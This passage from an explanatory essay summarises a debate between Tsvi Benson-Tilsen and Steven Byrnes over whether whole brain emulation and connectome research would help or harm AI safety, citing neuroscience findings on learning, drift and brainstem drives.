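The fullest argument against doing so is in *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, almost certainly by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT. The post links to TsviBT's notes, and someone replying to it addresses the author as a co-author of *Logical Induction*, which Benson-Tilsen co-wrote in 2016. The post probably dates from 2026, because it cites a 2025 report and the reply describes the paper as about a decade old.

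Benson-Tilsen argues that it is much easier to find an algorithm that works than to find the one people use. It is also easier to reward a network for being useful than for being human. When engineers fill a gap by training, they therefore make the copy more capable but hardly more like the person. He imagines a copy that is "just like a human on the scale of 30 seconds" but gradually becomes more alien because it doesn't learn the way humans do.

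Suppose, for example, that one kind of synaptic change in the brain fades as $e^{-t}$, with $t$ in days, but the trained replacement makes it permanent. After 30 seconds the real change has lost 0.03% of its strength, too little for any experiment to detect. After a week it has lost 99.9%, while the change in the replacement is still at full strength.

The brain contains processes that a short recording would miss. Animals learn to avoid a food even if they don't feel sick until hours after eating it. In 2015 Chinnakkaruppan Adaikkan and Kobi Rosenblum found two chemical changes in rodent cortex that may make this possible. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight.

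Training sometimes finds the right mechanism. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its connectome and trained the unknown values until the model could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with recordings of neurons from 26 earlier studies. Evidently, few mechanisms other than the fly's own could detect motion with that wiring. However, the model covers only vision and does not learn from experience, and Benson-Tilsen expects the drift to occur in learning.

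Builders could leave learning out of an emulation, but TsviBT thinks a person who worked properly for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. Builders would therefore be under pressure to add some kind of learning. He also argues in his notes that any highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. If so, even a copy that began with human motives could not rely on staying unchanged to keep them.

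One commenter replies that a sensible project would start with flies, mice and perhaps small primates, where ordinary researchers could check each emulation against living animals. This would catch much of the drift, since a mouse lives for only about two years, but it would miss faults that take decades to appear or that affect abilities mice lack. A human copy would have no living original to be compared with, because the scan destroys the brain.

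Benson-Tilsen answers that somebody else could take the mouse emulation, multiply its cortex and train it into a powerful AI. He therefore thinks that solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, although a complete human emulation would be very helpful. The commenter who suggested starting with flies considers this concern mostly irrelevant because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway.

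### What a connectome would reveal

Byrnes argued for connectomics in 2023, and he apparently also wrote the long reply defending it under Benson-Tilsen's post. He agrees that projects aimed at a complete human emulation are probably harmful, but thinks that mapping whole brains would help make AI safer.

Byrnes reasons that a connectome reveals different things about the cortex than about the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the cortex, it records what an animal has learned but not how the animal learned it. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on mouse cortex, so a complete map would add little that AI developers could use. The hypothalamus and brainstem consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a particular function, such as keeping track of loneliness. Byrnes says that scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000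 groups would take 300 years, but a connectome would at least show which ones to study first.

He also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. This suggests that a practical brain emulation would need simplifications, and engineers would have to know which details they could safely drop.

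Benson-Tilsen is unsure how much connectomes would help AI developers, but expects a published one to make partial emulations significantly easier to build. He also distrusts this style of argument, because people have often justified risky AI research by its safety benefits, and funders have been poor at telling when those people were wrong. He and Byrnes also disagree about timing. Byrnes has in mind a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, which would be too late if powerful AI arrives sooner.

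If Byrnes is right about drives, a system's origin doesn't reliably indicate its motives. A generic brain model with accurate human social drives might treat people better than a compressed copy of a kind person that had learned to sound kind but lacked the circuits that made the person care. The generic model would still count as neuromorphic AI by every standard applied to the historian. Building it would require knowledge of the hypothalamus and brainstem that scientists are acquiring slowly. A faithful copy could inherit the person's drives without that knowledge, provided the scan captured them.
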